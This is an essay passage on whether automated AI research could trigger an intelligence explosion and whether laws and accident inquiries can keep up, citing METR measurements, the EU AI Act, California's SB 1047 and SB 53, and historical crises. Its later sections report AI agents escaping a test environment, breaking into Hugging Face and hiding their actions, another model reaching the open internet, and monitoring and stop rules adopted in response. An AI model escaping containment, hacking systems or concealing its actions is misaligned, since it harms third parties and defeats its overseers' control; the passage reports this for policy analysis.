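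If only efficiency improved, a growing crowd of automated researchers would wait for people to finish the remaining tasks. If only capability improved, the company would have to spread the same computing power over more and more tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, so each has its own version of r:

- efficiency returns = λη/β
- capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β)

A 1% improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. The symbol σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another. Both returns must be above 1. In this model, people always keep some share of the research, but an explosion can still happen if that share shrinks quickly enough.

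Tadepalli estimates capability returns at 3.45 and efficiency returns at 1.07, the latter only just enough for an explosion. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that drew inputs at random from their likely ranges, an explosion happened 49% of the time. It happened in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The 49% therefore mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves, on which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. The model also covers only the computing power that runs automated researchers. An explosion would be less likely if shortages of computing power for experiments or training also slowed progress.

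Training also takes time. The largest runs can last three months or more, and adding researchers would not automatically shorten them. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) considers how the time between rounds of research could affect an explosion. If every new generation needed a three-month run, AI could improve in larger and larger jumps, but only four times a year. Companies might avoid the wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by training more efficiently. Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence of how much either approach could help.

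In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), Cunningham and colleagues study a lower threshold than an explosion, the point at which AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in human staff or computing power. Chan and colleagues rely on this work when they judge that AI is still below the threshold but probably getting close. An explosion as Chan and colleagues define it would require AI to cross this threshold, but AI progress could also accelerate quite slowly after crossing it.

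### Measuring what AI can do

The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

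Time horizons used to double about every seven months, so progress has accelerated. But the acceleration began in 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models. AI still wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code in January 2025, so it is unlikely to have caused much of the acceleration before then. A new research idea can speed up progress even if AI didn't help produce it.

The tasks also favour AI. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin points out that a computer can score every task automatically, none involves working with other AI agents, and few carry severe penalties for mistakes. He also objects that the human times came from a small, unrepresentative sample of people. METR acknowledged several of the differences from real work, and its November update added more open-ended tasks. The models did worse on those that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design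 new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Research also involves choosing what to investigate, and Tadepalli's model suggests that a weakness there could hold back everything else.

METR has also tested whether AI models can do AI research as cost-effectively as people. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 worth of work on each 1% gain in speed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already very fast version. Two made real gains, of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two others were random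 noise. The best of the six could compete with people only up to a budget of about $3,300. All six are older than the leading models of late 2026, so the result may already be out of date.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI has quickly taken over parts of AI development, according to the companies' own figures. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose to over 80% by May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Producing more code also does not necessarily lead to better models sooner.

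Asking staff how much AI helps them is not much more reliable. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for relying on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse answer choices. Earlier METR research found that people judge such effects badly. By October, employees who used Anthropic's strongest internal model were reporting that it made them about 12 times as productive. Even if they were right, the company would not develop AI 12 times as fast. For example, if staff did 55% of their work 12 times as fast and the rest at the old speed, they would finish everything only about twice as fast.

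METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reached a similar figure by other means. Over about 11 weeks, METR's researchers studied internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

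The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident Anthropic had not simply scaled up training faster than before. METR's researchers attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but considered that number very uncertain. Anthropic's staff mostly used AI as an assistant, and AI working fully autonomously still contributed little. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this because it had changed its mind several times during the study. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

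The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. That explanation no longer works when the unreleased models are included. But METR's comparison might still exaggerate the change, because the index favours tasks that are easy to check and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

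A doubling of speed is comparable to the step change that Dean Ball describes and far less than a tenfold increase. It happened while people still directed the research, whereas the growth model assumes full automation, so METR's result neither confirms nor refutes the model's estimate of r. The result does show that AI can speed up research considerably before it automates all of it, a possibility that METR had criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking.

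OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence, based on how well its models predict text. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Its perplexity measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, who is also one of Chan's co-authors, gives the logarithm of perplexity for the company's models since 2022. The logarithm was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has now fallen below 0.8.

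Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same set of the company's own code. The measure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. The faster rate is based on models from less than a year.

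AI may have had little to do with it. The company credits the improvement mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) similarly suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and then the results of two years of research arrived at once in a model from around March 2026. That would produce a sharp bend in the curve without any help from AI, and the recent pace might not last once the company had used up the backlog.

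The measure has limits. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models became much more capable. Most of those gains came from later stages of training, which perplexity does not cover. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured perplexity. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible. Pachocki expects that AI could bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it already has in mathematics, but the curve doesn't yet show this happening.

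### Why some researchers doubt an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that people who predict an explosion carry a heavy burden of proof, because they claim that growth will accelerate and then stay extremely fast through many rounds of improvement. Thorstad finds their arguments too weak for such a strong claim. He objects that good ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and physical limits eventually apply. He also doubts that intelligence rises in proportion to things like computing speed. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists the AI researcher François Chollet among critics who also point to diminishing returns or basic limits on self-improvement.

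Thorstad's doubt about proportionality also applies to the growth model, which assumes that software twice as good does twice as much research. Chan and colleagues admit that this assumption is questionable when the improvement is in capability. The 2026 measurements meet part of the burden of proof because they suggest that AI has begun to speed up its own development. They cannot show that this will continue for many more rounds, which is the claim Thorstad disputes most.

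The technology writer Ramez Naam objects to the measurements instead. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on benchmarks with records of how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. On real tasks there, AI succeeded 80% of the time only when the work would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI or nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for vague instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark overestimate these lengths by factors of 33 and 41. AI would soon close such a gap if the length of task it can do kept doubling every few months, but Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October 2026.

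These figures are the best evidence against an early explosion, because they come from the work that would have to drive it. They are still consistent with METR's finding. An assistant that reliably does short jobs can speed up a research team while people choose the jobs and combine the results. That kind of help might double the pace of progress without increasing it further. The slow growth is harder to interpret, because the data cover only a few months and researchers may give AI harder work as they come to trust it.

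The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano question what caused the acceleration. Naam reports that they find faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it, and that they leave open how much AI contributed. METR ruled out only faster growth in the computing power used for training, so a company might have sped up by hiring more people or running more experiments. If spending levelled off and AI kept improving at the new pace, AI would probably be causing much of the improvement. If progress slowed along with spending, the loop would be weaker than METR believes.

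## Laws that take years and progress that takes months

Officials seldom expect to get a rule right on the first try, so they need time to correct it before the technology changes too much. AI's recent acceleration, whatever its cause, is already making this harder, because ordinary lawmaking takes years even when nothing goes wrong.

### How long it takes to make a rule

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, a little over 39 months later. The original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, halfway through the negotiations, and the final text includes a set of rules for such models.

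The Act's parts apply on different dates, so there was a further wait after it came into force. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists these dates. Bans on certain practices applied from February 2025, and duties for companies that make general-purpose models applied from August 2025. Rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, education and policing, were to follow in August 2026, but the technical standards for these systems were late, and so was much of the official guidance. A code of practice for general-purpose models came out in July 2025, two months after its deadline and about three weeks before the duties it covers took effect. Nearly a year after member states were due to appoint supervisory authorities, only a few had told the Commission whom to contact.

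So the EU delayed the high-risk rules. The Commission submitted an amendment on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The final text appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the rules were due to apply. Most of them now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as toys and lifts apply from August 2028. By then, more than seven years will have passed since the original proposal.

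Eight months is quick for an EU law, but most of the urgency came from the deadline, and legislators can agree on a delay more easily than on a new duty. In a statement published by the EU's diplomatic service, *Artificial Intelligence* (EEAS, 2026), a Cypriot minister called the amendment proof that Europe can act with "unity, ambition and speed". The amendment did include a new ban, which took effect in December 2026, on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent.

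American agencies can be slower still. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, timed 58 major safety standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. They took 93 months on average from the first public step to the final rule, and 39 of those months came after OSHA published a proposal. The quickest took 15 months and the slowest about 19 years. Officials and outside experts blamed a growing list of required procedures, shifting priorities within the agency, and courts that demand extensive evidence.

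OSHA has to meet a stricter test in court than most agencies do, so its averages probably exaggerate how slow American rule-making is in general. It also moved faster when Congress or a court set a timetable. This happened for nine of the 58 standards, which took 55 months on average, partly because Congress excused OSHA from some procedures, such as public comment, for at least three of them.

Public comment is one of the shorter stages of rulemaking. US agencies usually allow 30 to 60 days for it, and in 2026 the EU gave people 65 days to respond to draft guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk.

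### How much progress fits into each step

Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI progress sped up tenfold, a year's worth would take five weeks. A 60-day comment period would then cover 600 days, or about 20 months, of progress at today's pace. In the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026, the longest time horizon that METR measured rose from about an hour to as much as 27 hours. Someone who commented on the first day would be describing systems about that far behind the ones in use on the last day.

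The table shows the same calculation for longer steps. It also shows what would happen after another doubling of pace like the one METR found at Anthropic.

| Step | Time it takes | Progress at twice today's pace | Progress at ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public comment period | 60 days | 4 months' worth | 20 months' worth |
| Amendment of the EU AI Act, proposal to publication | 8 months | 16 months' worth | nearly 7 years' worth |
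| Quickest of the 58 OSHA standards | 15 months | 2.5 years' worth | 12.5 years' worth |
| EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 6.5 years' worth | 33 years' worth |
| Average OSHA standard, first public step to final rule | 93 months | 15.5 years' worth | 77.5 years' worth |

The largest numbers in the last column are not forecasts, because nobody knows whether progress could stay that fast for years. The figures for the shorter steps are more realistic because the pace would need to last only a few months.

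A slow law can fall far behind AI even without an intelligence explosion. Suppose a new law takes 40 months, about as long as the AI Act, and AI keeps improving at a steady rate. If training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the estimate that Chan and colleagues use, it would double about 8.9 times in that period. A company could then train a model of a given ability with about 1/470 of the computing power it would have needed when the law was proposed. If progress accelerated as in their worked example, the same improvement would take less than 20 months.

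Small differences in the estimated annual gain become large over several years. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse put the gain in training efficiency at about threefold a year, roughly half the rate that Chan and colleagues use. Over 40 months, that compounds to about 39-fold, a twelfth of the result at Chan and colleagues' rate. Either gain would cause problems for a law that used computing power to decide which models to cover, but a legislature might plan quite differently for each.

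The pace of AI progress also changes while legislators work. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that its index of AI ability began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. A forecast based on the previous two years would have been far too low, and if progress slows, a forecast based on today's trend could be just as far too high.

A 470-fold gain in efficiency does not make AI 470 times as useful or as dangerous, so the arithmetic also doesn't measure how much a delay matters. Delay does less damage to the EU's rules on hiring, for example, than to rules about the companies that build AI. The hiring rules concern how employers treat applicants, and an employer can discriminate with an old model or a new one. Many employers will also be slow to change their software. What AI companies can do, however, changes with every generation of models.

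### How a threshold goes stale

In the summer of 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most powerful AI models. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that Winter and Bullock describe as state of the art. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model. If the bill had become law, a model near the frontier would have fallen far below its cost threshold within months.

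The law would still have applied to any company that went on spending more than $100 million on a model, so Winter and Bullock slightly overstate the problem when they conclude that the threshold would have been more or less obsolete. But it would have missed cheaper models of similar ability, and correcting this would have taken a new bill and probably many months. Earlier drafts had no cost threshold and let officials update the definition more easily. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the threshold to reassure start-ups that the bill would not affect them. Officials cannot easily change a fixed sum, which makes it reassuring but also lets it go out of date.

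The state's next attempt was quick. On 9 July 2025, the bill's sponsor announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was turning a narrower bill, SB 53, into a transparency law for the largest AI companies. Newsom signed it less than three months later, on 29 September, and its main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026. According to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the Argentine newspaper La Nación, SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning.

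Eleven months after the law took effect, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less computation than the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOPs. McCandlish also said the threshold had left one serious incident outside the rules, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, so the proposal does not look self-serving.

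SB 53 partly protects against this problem. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, any model above the threshold, and it requires the largest such developers to publish a safety framework every year. A large developer therefore has this duty after a single model above the threshold, even if its later models are smaller.

Lowering the threshold to a tenth would help only briefly. If training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the computing power needed for a given ability falls to a tenth in about 15 months. At ten times today's pace, it would take about six and a half weeks, so a legislature would have to revise the threshold several times in a single session.

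Winter and Bullock would rather leave such definitions to an agency, which can usually revise a regulation faster than a legislature can amend a statute. They accept that this gives considerable power to unelected officials, and would have Congress and the White House supervise them. The evidence from OSHA suggests a more practical difficulty, since an agency that needs 39 months to turn a proposal into a final rule is no faster than the EU was with the whole AI Act. An agency's speed therefore depends largely on the procedure that the legislature prescribes. Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency told GAO that it helps to have a legal duty to review certain air-quality standards regularly, a duty that OSHA does not have.

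OSHA's first standards show what can happen when an agency can adopt rules quickly but has no quick way to revise them. Congress told the new agency to adopt existing industry standards within two years and let it skip the usual procedures, including public comment. About four decades later, GAO found that the vast majority of those standards had not changed, despite great advances in machinery and equipment. The shortcut had applied only to adopting the standards, and revising them required the full process.

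### A century of decisions in ten years

Faster procedures would help less if the people who follow them became the bottleneck. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining that everything invented and discovered between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. The first people would have walked on the moon in 1929. The first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. If political events had sped up as well, the Second World War would have lasted about seven months, and thirty newly independent countries would have written their constitutions within a year.

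If the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 had unfolded ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real deliberations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks."

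If everything sped up tenfold, including people's thoughts, nobody would notice and history would run as before. The danger comes from technology speeding up while people do not. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version of the thought experiment, in which technology develops over the century just as it did, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would face the same inventions and disputes with a tenth of the time to think about them.

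The second version is the better guide to an intelligence explosion. The missile crisis lasted 13 days largely because ships had to cross an ocean and two governments had to exchange messages and debate internally. Faster research would not have shortened those steps, but it would have brought the next crisis sooner, perhaps before officials had finished dealing with the last one. The time available for a single decision would shrink only where a new weapon or system left less warning, as happened when missiles replaced bombers.

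Much of lawmaking consists of people persuading each other. Legislators have to form majorities, and diplomats have to find out what the other side will accept. AI might draft the texts and analyse the options in minutes, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect good decisions to still depend on the speed of human brains and on fixed institutional schedules. They also doubt that governments could postpone every decision until much more capable AI can advise them, because some choices would arise before then and others would be hard to reverse. However, their thought experiment assumes a century of progress across all technology. If the explosion stayed mostly within AI research, far fewer new questions would reach legislators, at least for the first few months.

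### When governments have acted fast

Governments sometimes act quickly. After the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, the US Congress took less than a year to pass the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put nuclear technology under a new civilian commission. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008, and President George W. Bush signed a $700 billion rescue for the financial system 18 days later, even though the House of Representatives had rejected a first version. Pfizer and BioNTech announced on 9 November 2020 that their Covid-19 vaccine worked, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it on 11 December.

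If AI advanced at ten times today's pace, 18 days would bring six months' worth of progress at the current rate, and the FDA's 32 days would bring nearly eleven months' worth. Even so, an official could still be dealing with roughly the same technology at the end of either period. The year that Congress spent on the Atomic Energy Act would bring a decade's worth of progress.

The year between Hiroshima and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did no great harm, because the technology was not advancing very quickly and the government controlled nearly all of it. The army ran the factories, the state employed or paid most of the experts, and no other country tested a bomb until 1949. War Department lawyers had also begun drafting a bill before Hiroshima. Even so, the Act left almost no room for private nuclear power, and Congress replaced it in 1954. With AI, private companies own the most advanced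 systems and know the most about them.

The bank rescue is more encouraging. Everyone could see share prices falling, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve already had staff who understood banks. The Treasury first meant to buy bad mortgage assets, but within two weeks of the law's signing it announced it would put money directly into the banks. The law gave it enough discretion to change its plan without going back to Congress. SB 1047 would not have given officials that freedom over its $100 million threshold. But the rescue consisted mostly of spending money, which is much quicker than writing rules of conduct. Congress did not pass its main reform of financial regulation until July 2010, and agencies then spent years filling in the details.

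The vaccine decision relied on a power the FDA had held since 2004, when Congress allowed it to authorise medical products in an emergency before full approval. Companies also knew how to run a vaccine trial, and the FDA knew how to judge one. Even so, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a key meeting of the FDA's advisers took place almost a month after the trial results. They suggest one reason may have been a rule requiring 15 days' public notice. The rule may not have caused much delay, because the companies applied only on 20 November and the FDA needed to examine their data. In an intelligence explosion, however, five months' worth of progress would happen in 15 days.

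Agencies may also leave emergency powers unused. OSHA can issue temporary standards when workers face an urgent hazard, but as of 2012 it had not issued one since 1983, because it found the required evidence too hard to assemble. That evidence would be even harder to collect in an intelligence explosion, since much of it would concern abilities that AI was about to gain.

An intelligence explosion might not look like a crisis until late. A bank failure becomes public within the hour, whereas the early months of an explosion could consist of better results inside a few companies. Officials and experts also have a poor record of recognizing exponential growth. Winter and Bullock note that in early 2020 epidemiologists dismissed Covid-19 as less common than flu, and that for more than a decade the International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar power would level off while it grew by about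 25% a year. An accident or a cyberattack might alert everyone at once, but it could come after most of the acceleration, and officials might focus on the incident rather than on the research behind it.

The lack of agencies to oversee AI is less of a problem than it was. The EU has an AI Office, which gained powers in the 2026 amendment, and the United States and Britain have government bodies that test advanced models. But none of them has anything like the Federal Reserve's experience or authority, which would take years to build.

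The weakest part of a government's emergency response would be its tools, because nobody has ever had to slow down or redirect an intelligence explosion. In 2008, by contrast, governments had long experience of propping up banks, and in 2020 doctors had been vaccinating people for more than two centuries. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop ways of pausing particular AI research jobs in data centres, which implies that they cannot yet do so reliably. Officials could order a company to stop without understanding its systems in detail, but they would need legal authority. If they had to ask a legislature for it, even a law passed as quickly as SB 53, which took 82 days from the sponsor's announcement to the governor's signature, would come after more than two years' worth of progress.

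## Learning from accidents when one may be too large to recover from

Societies have put up with safety rules that come only after harm because each accident led to an inquiry, which led to a rule, which led to fewer accidents of that kind.

### From accident to rule

On 2 August 1985, a Delta Air Lines jet approaching Dallas flew into wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, beneath a thunderstorm and crashed, killing 137 people. Between 1964 and 1985, wind shear caused or contributed to 26 major airliner accidents in the United States that killed 620 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but does not regulate airlines, reported on the Dallas crash about a year later. In 1988 the Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to install warning devices by 1993. Wind shear brought down another US airliner in 1994, killing 37 people, and the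 NTSB found that a software flaw had prevented the new device from giving a warning. Such crashes have been very rare since.

The Flash Crash shows a faster version of the same process. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell to almost 1,000 points (about 9%) below the previous day's close, mostly within minutes, and then recovered much of the loss in about twenty minutes. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. On 10 June, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a rule that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price had moved 10% in the previous five. The SEC could act before the full official report came out on 30 September because a pause gives people time to think, regardless of what caused the fall. Regulators replaced the rule with a more refined one in 2013, and adjusted the new rule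 after it produced nearly 1,300 trading halts on one day in August 2015.

"AI as Normal Technology", an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, cites these trading curbs as evidence that governments can regulate risky new uses of AI as they arise. That conclusion is reasonable if the first failures are about as bad as the Flash Crash.

### What could break the cycle

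Learning from accidents works when they are small enough to survive, when they happen often enough to reveal a pattern, and when the technology stays the same long enough for the findings to apply. An intelligence explosion could undermine all three conditions.

The deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two jumbo jets on Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. Few crashes could kill many more, because an aircraft holds only so many passengers. The harm from an AI accident has no such obvious limit. Even an accident far short of human extinction might be hard to investigate because, unlike a plane crash, it might still be happening. Chan and colleagues warn that highly capable systems could keep running outside their owners' computers, in networks that people would struggle to contain.

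Faster progress also means fewer small accidents at each level of ability. Suppose some kind of AI accident happens about once a year. At today's pace, each one involves systems a year more advanced than the last, so investigators can watch the danger grow. If progress were ten times faster, the next accident would involve systems that were more advanced by ten years' progress at today's pace. It could be the first of its kind at anything like that level of ability, with no smaller one to learn from beforehand. But an explosion would also put many more AI systems to work, which might make minor accidents more common.

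The findings could also go out of date. Airlines in 1993 still flew many of the same types of aircraft as in 1985. But suppose an AI model causes an accident and the inquiry takes a year, as the one into the Dallas crash did. By the time the report comes out, the developer will have released three newer models if it releases one every four months, or twelve if it releases one every month.

How much this matters depends on what the inquiry finds. Wind shear is dangerous to any airliner, so the Dallas findings would have been useful even if manufacturers had replaced every aircraft in the meantime. If investigators found that a company had not been watching its test systems, the company could fix that before it tested the next model. But if they learned why one model had ignored its instructions, that might be of little use for a successor that the company had trained differently. Lessons about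 how companies behave should therefore stay useful longer than lessons about particular models, at least while people still run the companies' research.

### Threats that spread by themselves

A correct lesson helps only once somebody acts on it. Chan and colleagues expect AI to speed up some threats more than the defences against them. In their example, AI could help to design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one patient at a time.

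Design took up little of the time needed to get a Covid-19 vaccine. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design in January 2020, within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence, and the United States authorised the vaccine in December. An AI that designed it instantly would have saved a few days out of eleven months. AI might also speed up trials or manufacturing, but probably not nearly as much as design. Meanwhile, if infections double every three days, they increase about a thousandfold in a month.

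The mismatch could be worse if discoveries came in an unlucky order. For example, models that could help someone make a biological weapon might arrive before companies had good safeguards against misuse. There might be a few years to correct this at today's pace, but perhaps a few months in an explosion. Defences built beforehand, such as stockpiles of protective equipment, would avoid some of the delay.

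Attack and defence are more evenly matched in computer security. Chan and colleagues think both could move at the speed of AI, because software can find weaknesses and also repair them. They add that defenders may still have to wait for slow human organisations. For example, a hospital isn't protected by a repair until it installs it.

Testimony at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 supports both points. Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos told senators that AI was making attacks on industrial systems faster and easier, though not necessarily producing new kinds of attack (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). An attacker who used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. That defence was cheap and needed no AI, but Gaudette said that many small and midsize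 American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks.

### A warning and the response to it

An accident in July 2026 was about the right size to learn from. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when hundreds of its AI agents escaped the test environment, broke into the systems of the hosting company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and informed the public on 21 July, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*. The company said the incident had not affected its customers' data.

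After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports. Anthropic announced the findings on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. Airlines study near misses in a similar way.

Three cases in 140,000 is about one in 47,000. At that rate, a million automated researchers each doing one task a day would cause about 21 break-ins a day. The real number might be far lower, because ordinary research should be safer than tests that ask a model to hack. Still, a failure rate that is tolerable in testing could be unacceptable across the huge automated workforce of an intelligence explosion.

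OpenAI announced changes on 18 August, four weeks after its disclosure. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned runs of one kind of training were still on hold. New monitoring tools were to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff could not confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they had to stop the run. OpenAI expected the new controls to increase the computing power needed for parts of its training by an average of 20%. Like the trading pause of 2010, the stopping rule can work before anyone knows what has gone wrong.

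The incident may not have been the only reason for the safeguards. OpenAI told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "critical" cybersecurity risk, and its policy required a pause at that level.

The inquiry was quick too. OpenAI and two independent research organisations published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), 36 days after the disclosure. The Dallas crash inquiry took about a year. But if progress were ten times faster than today, 36 days would bring about as much of it as a year does now. The outside researchers also took part because OpenAI had asked them to help, whereas the NTSB can investigate a crash even if the airline objects.

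In late September, OpenAI again halted training and testing of its most advanced models because one had escaped its test environment and reached the open internet. Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump* reports that the company had already strengthened its security and monitoring. It also decided not to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed its safety requirements. The second escape suggests that the first fixes were not enough, but OpenAI's willingness to stop suggests that it had learned something.

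Governments acted more slowly, and much of what they did was not binding. Within days of the disclosure, members of the US House of Representatives proposed independent security audits and an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let officials order dangerous models to be shut down, according to Henrys's *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*. Congress had passed neither by early December. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers still had no clear consensus on what a law should contain.

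Responses to recent AI incidents suggest that people can agree an accident was serious and still draw opposite lessons from it. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. One clause covers models that hack into systems in unintended ways. The accord creates no new legal duties (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump considered the incidents further evidence that the industry could police itself. The next day, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told the Senate that they were "warning shots" and that people might not be so lucky next time.

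California moved faster than Congress. On 9 September, Governor Newsom signed two laws that set standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But legislators had introduced both bills in 2025, so the incident can at most have helped them pass. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that nine days after signing them, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024.

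The EU already had a law in place. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety and security. But the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, so lawyers doubt that it covers the July incident. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act could apply if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market. By mid-October the Commission had not found any violation.

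This is not a bad record by the standards of earlier technologies. The wind-shear rule took about three years, and Congress had had only four and a half months. The SEC took five weeks after the Flash Crash, but it already had authority over the exchanges. But in an intelligence explosion, the next accident could easily come before the law meant to prevent it.

### Starting with small jobs

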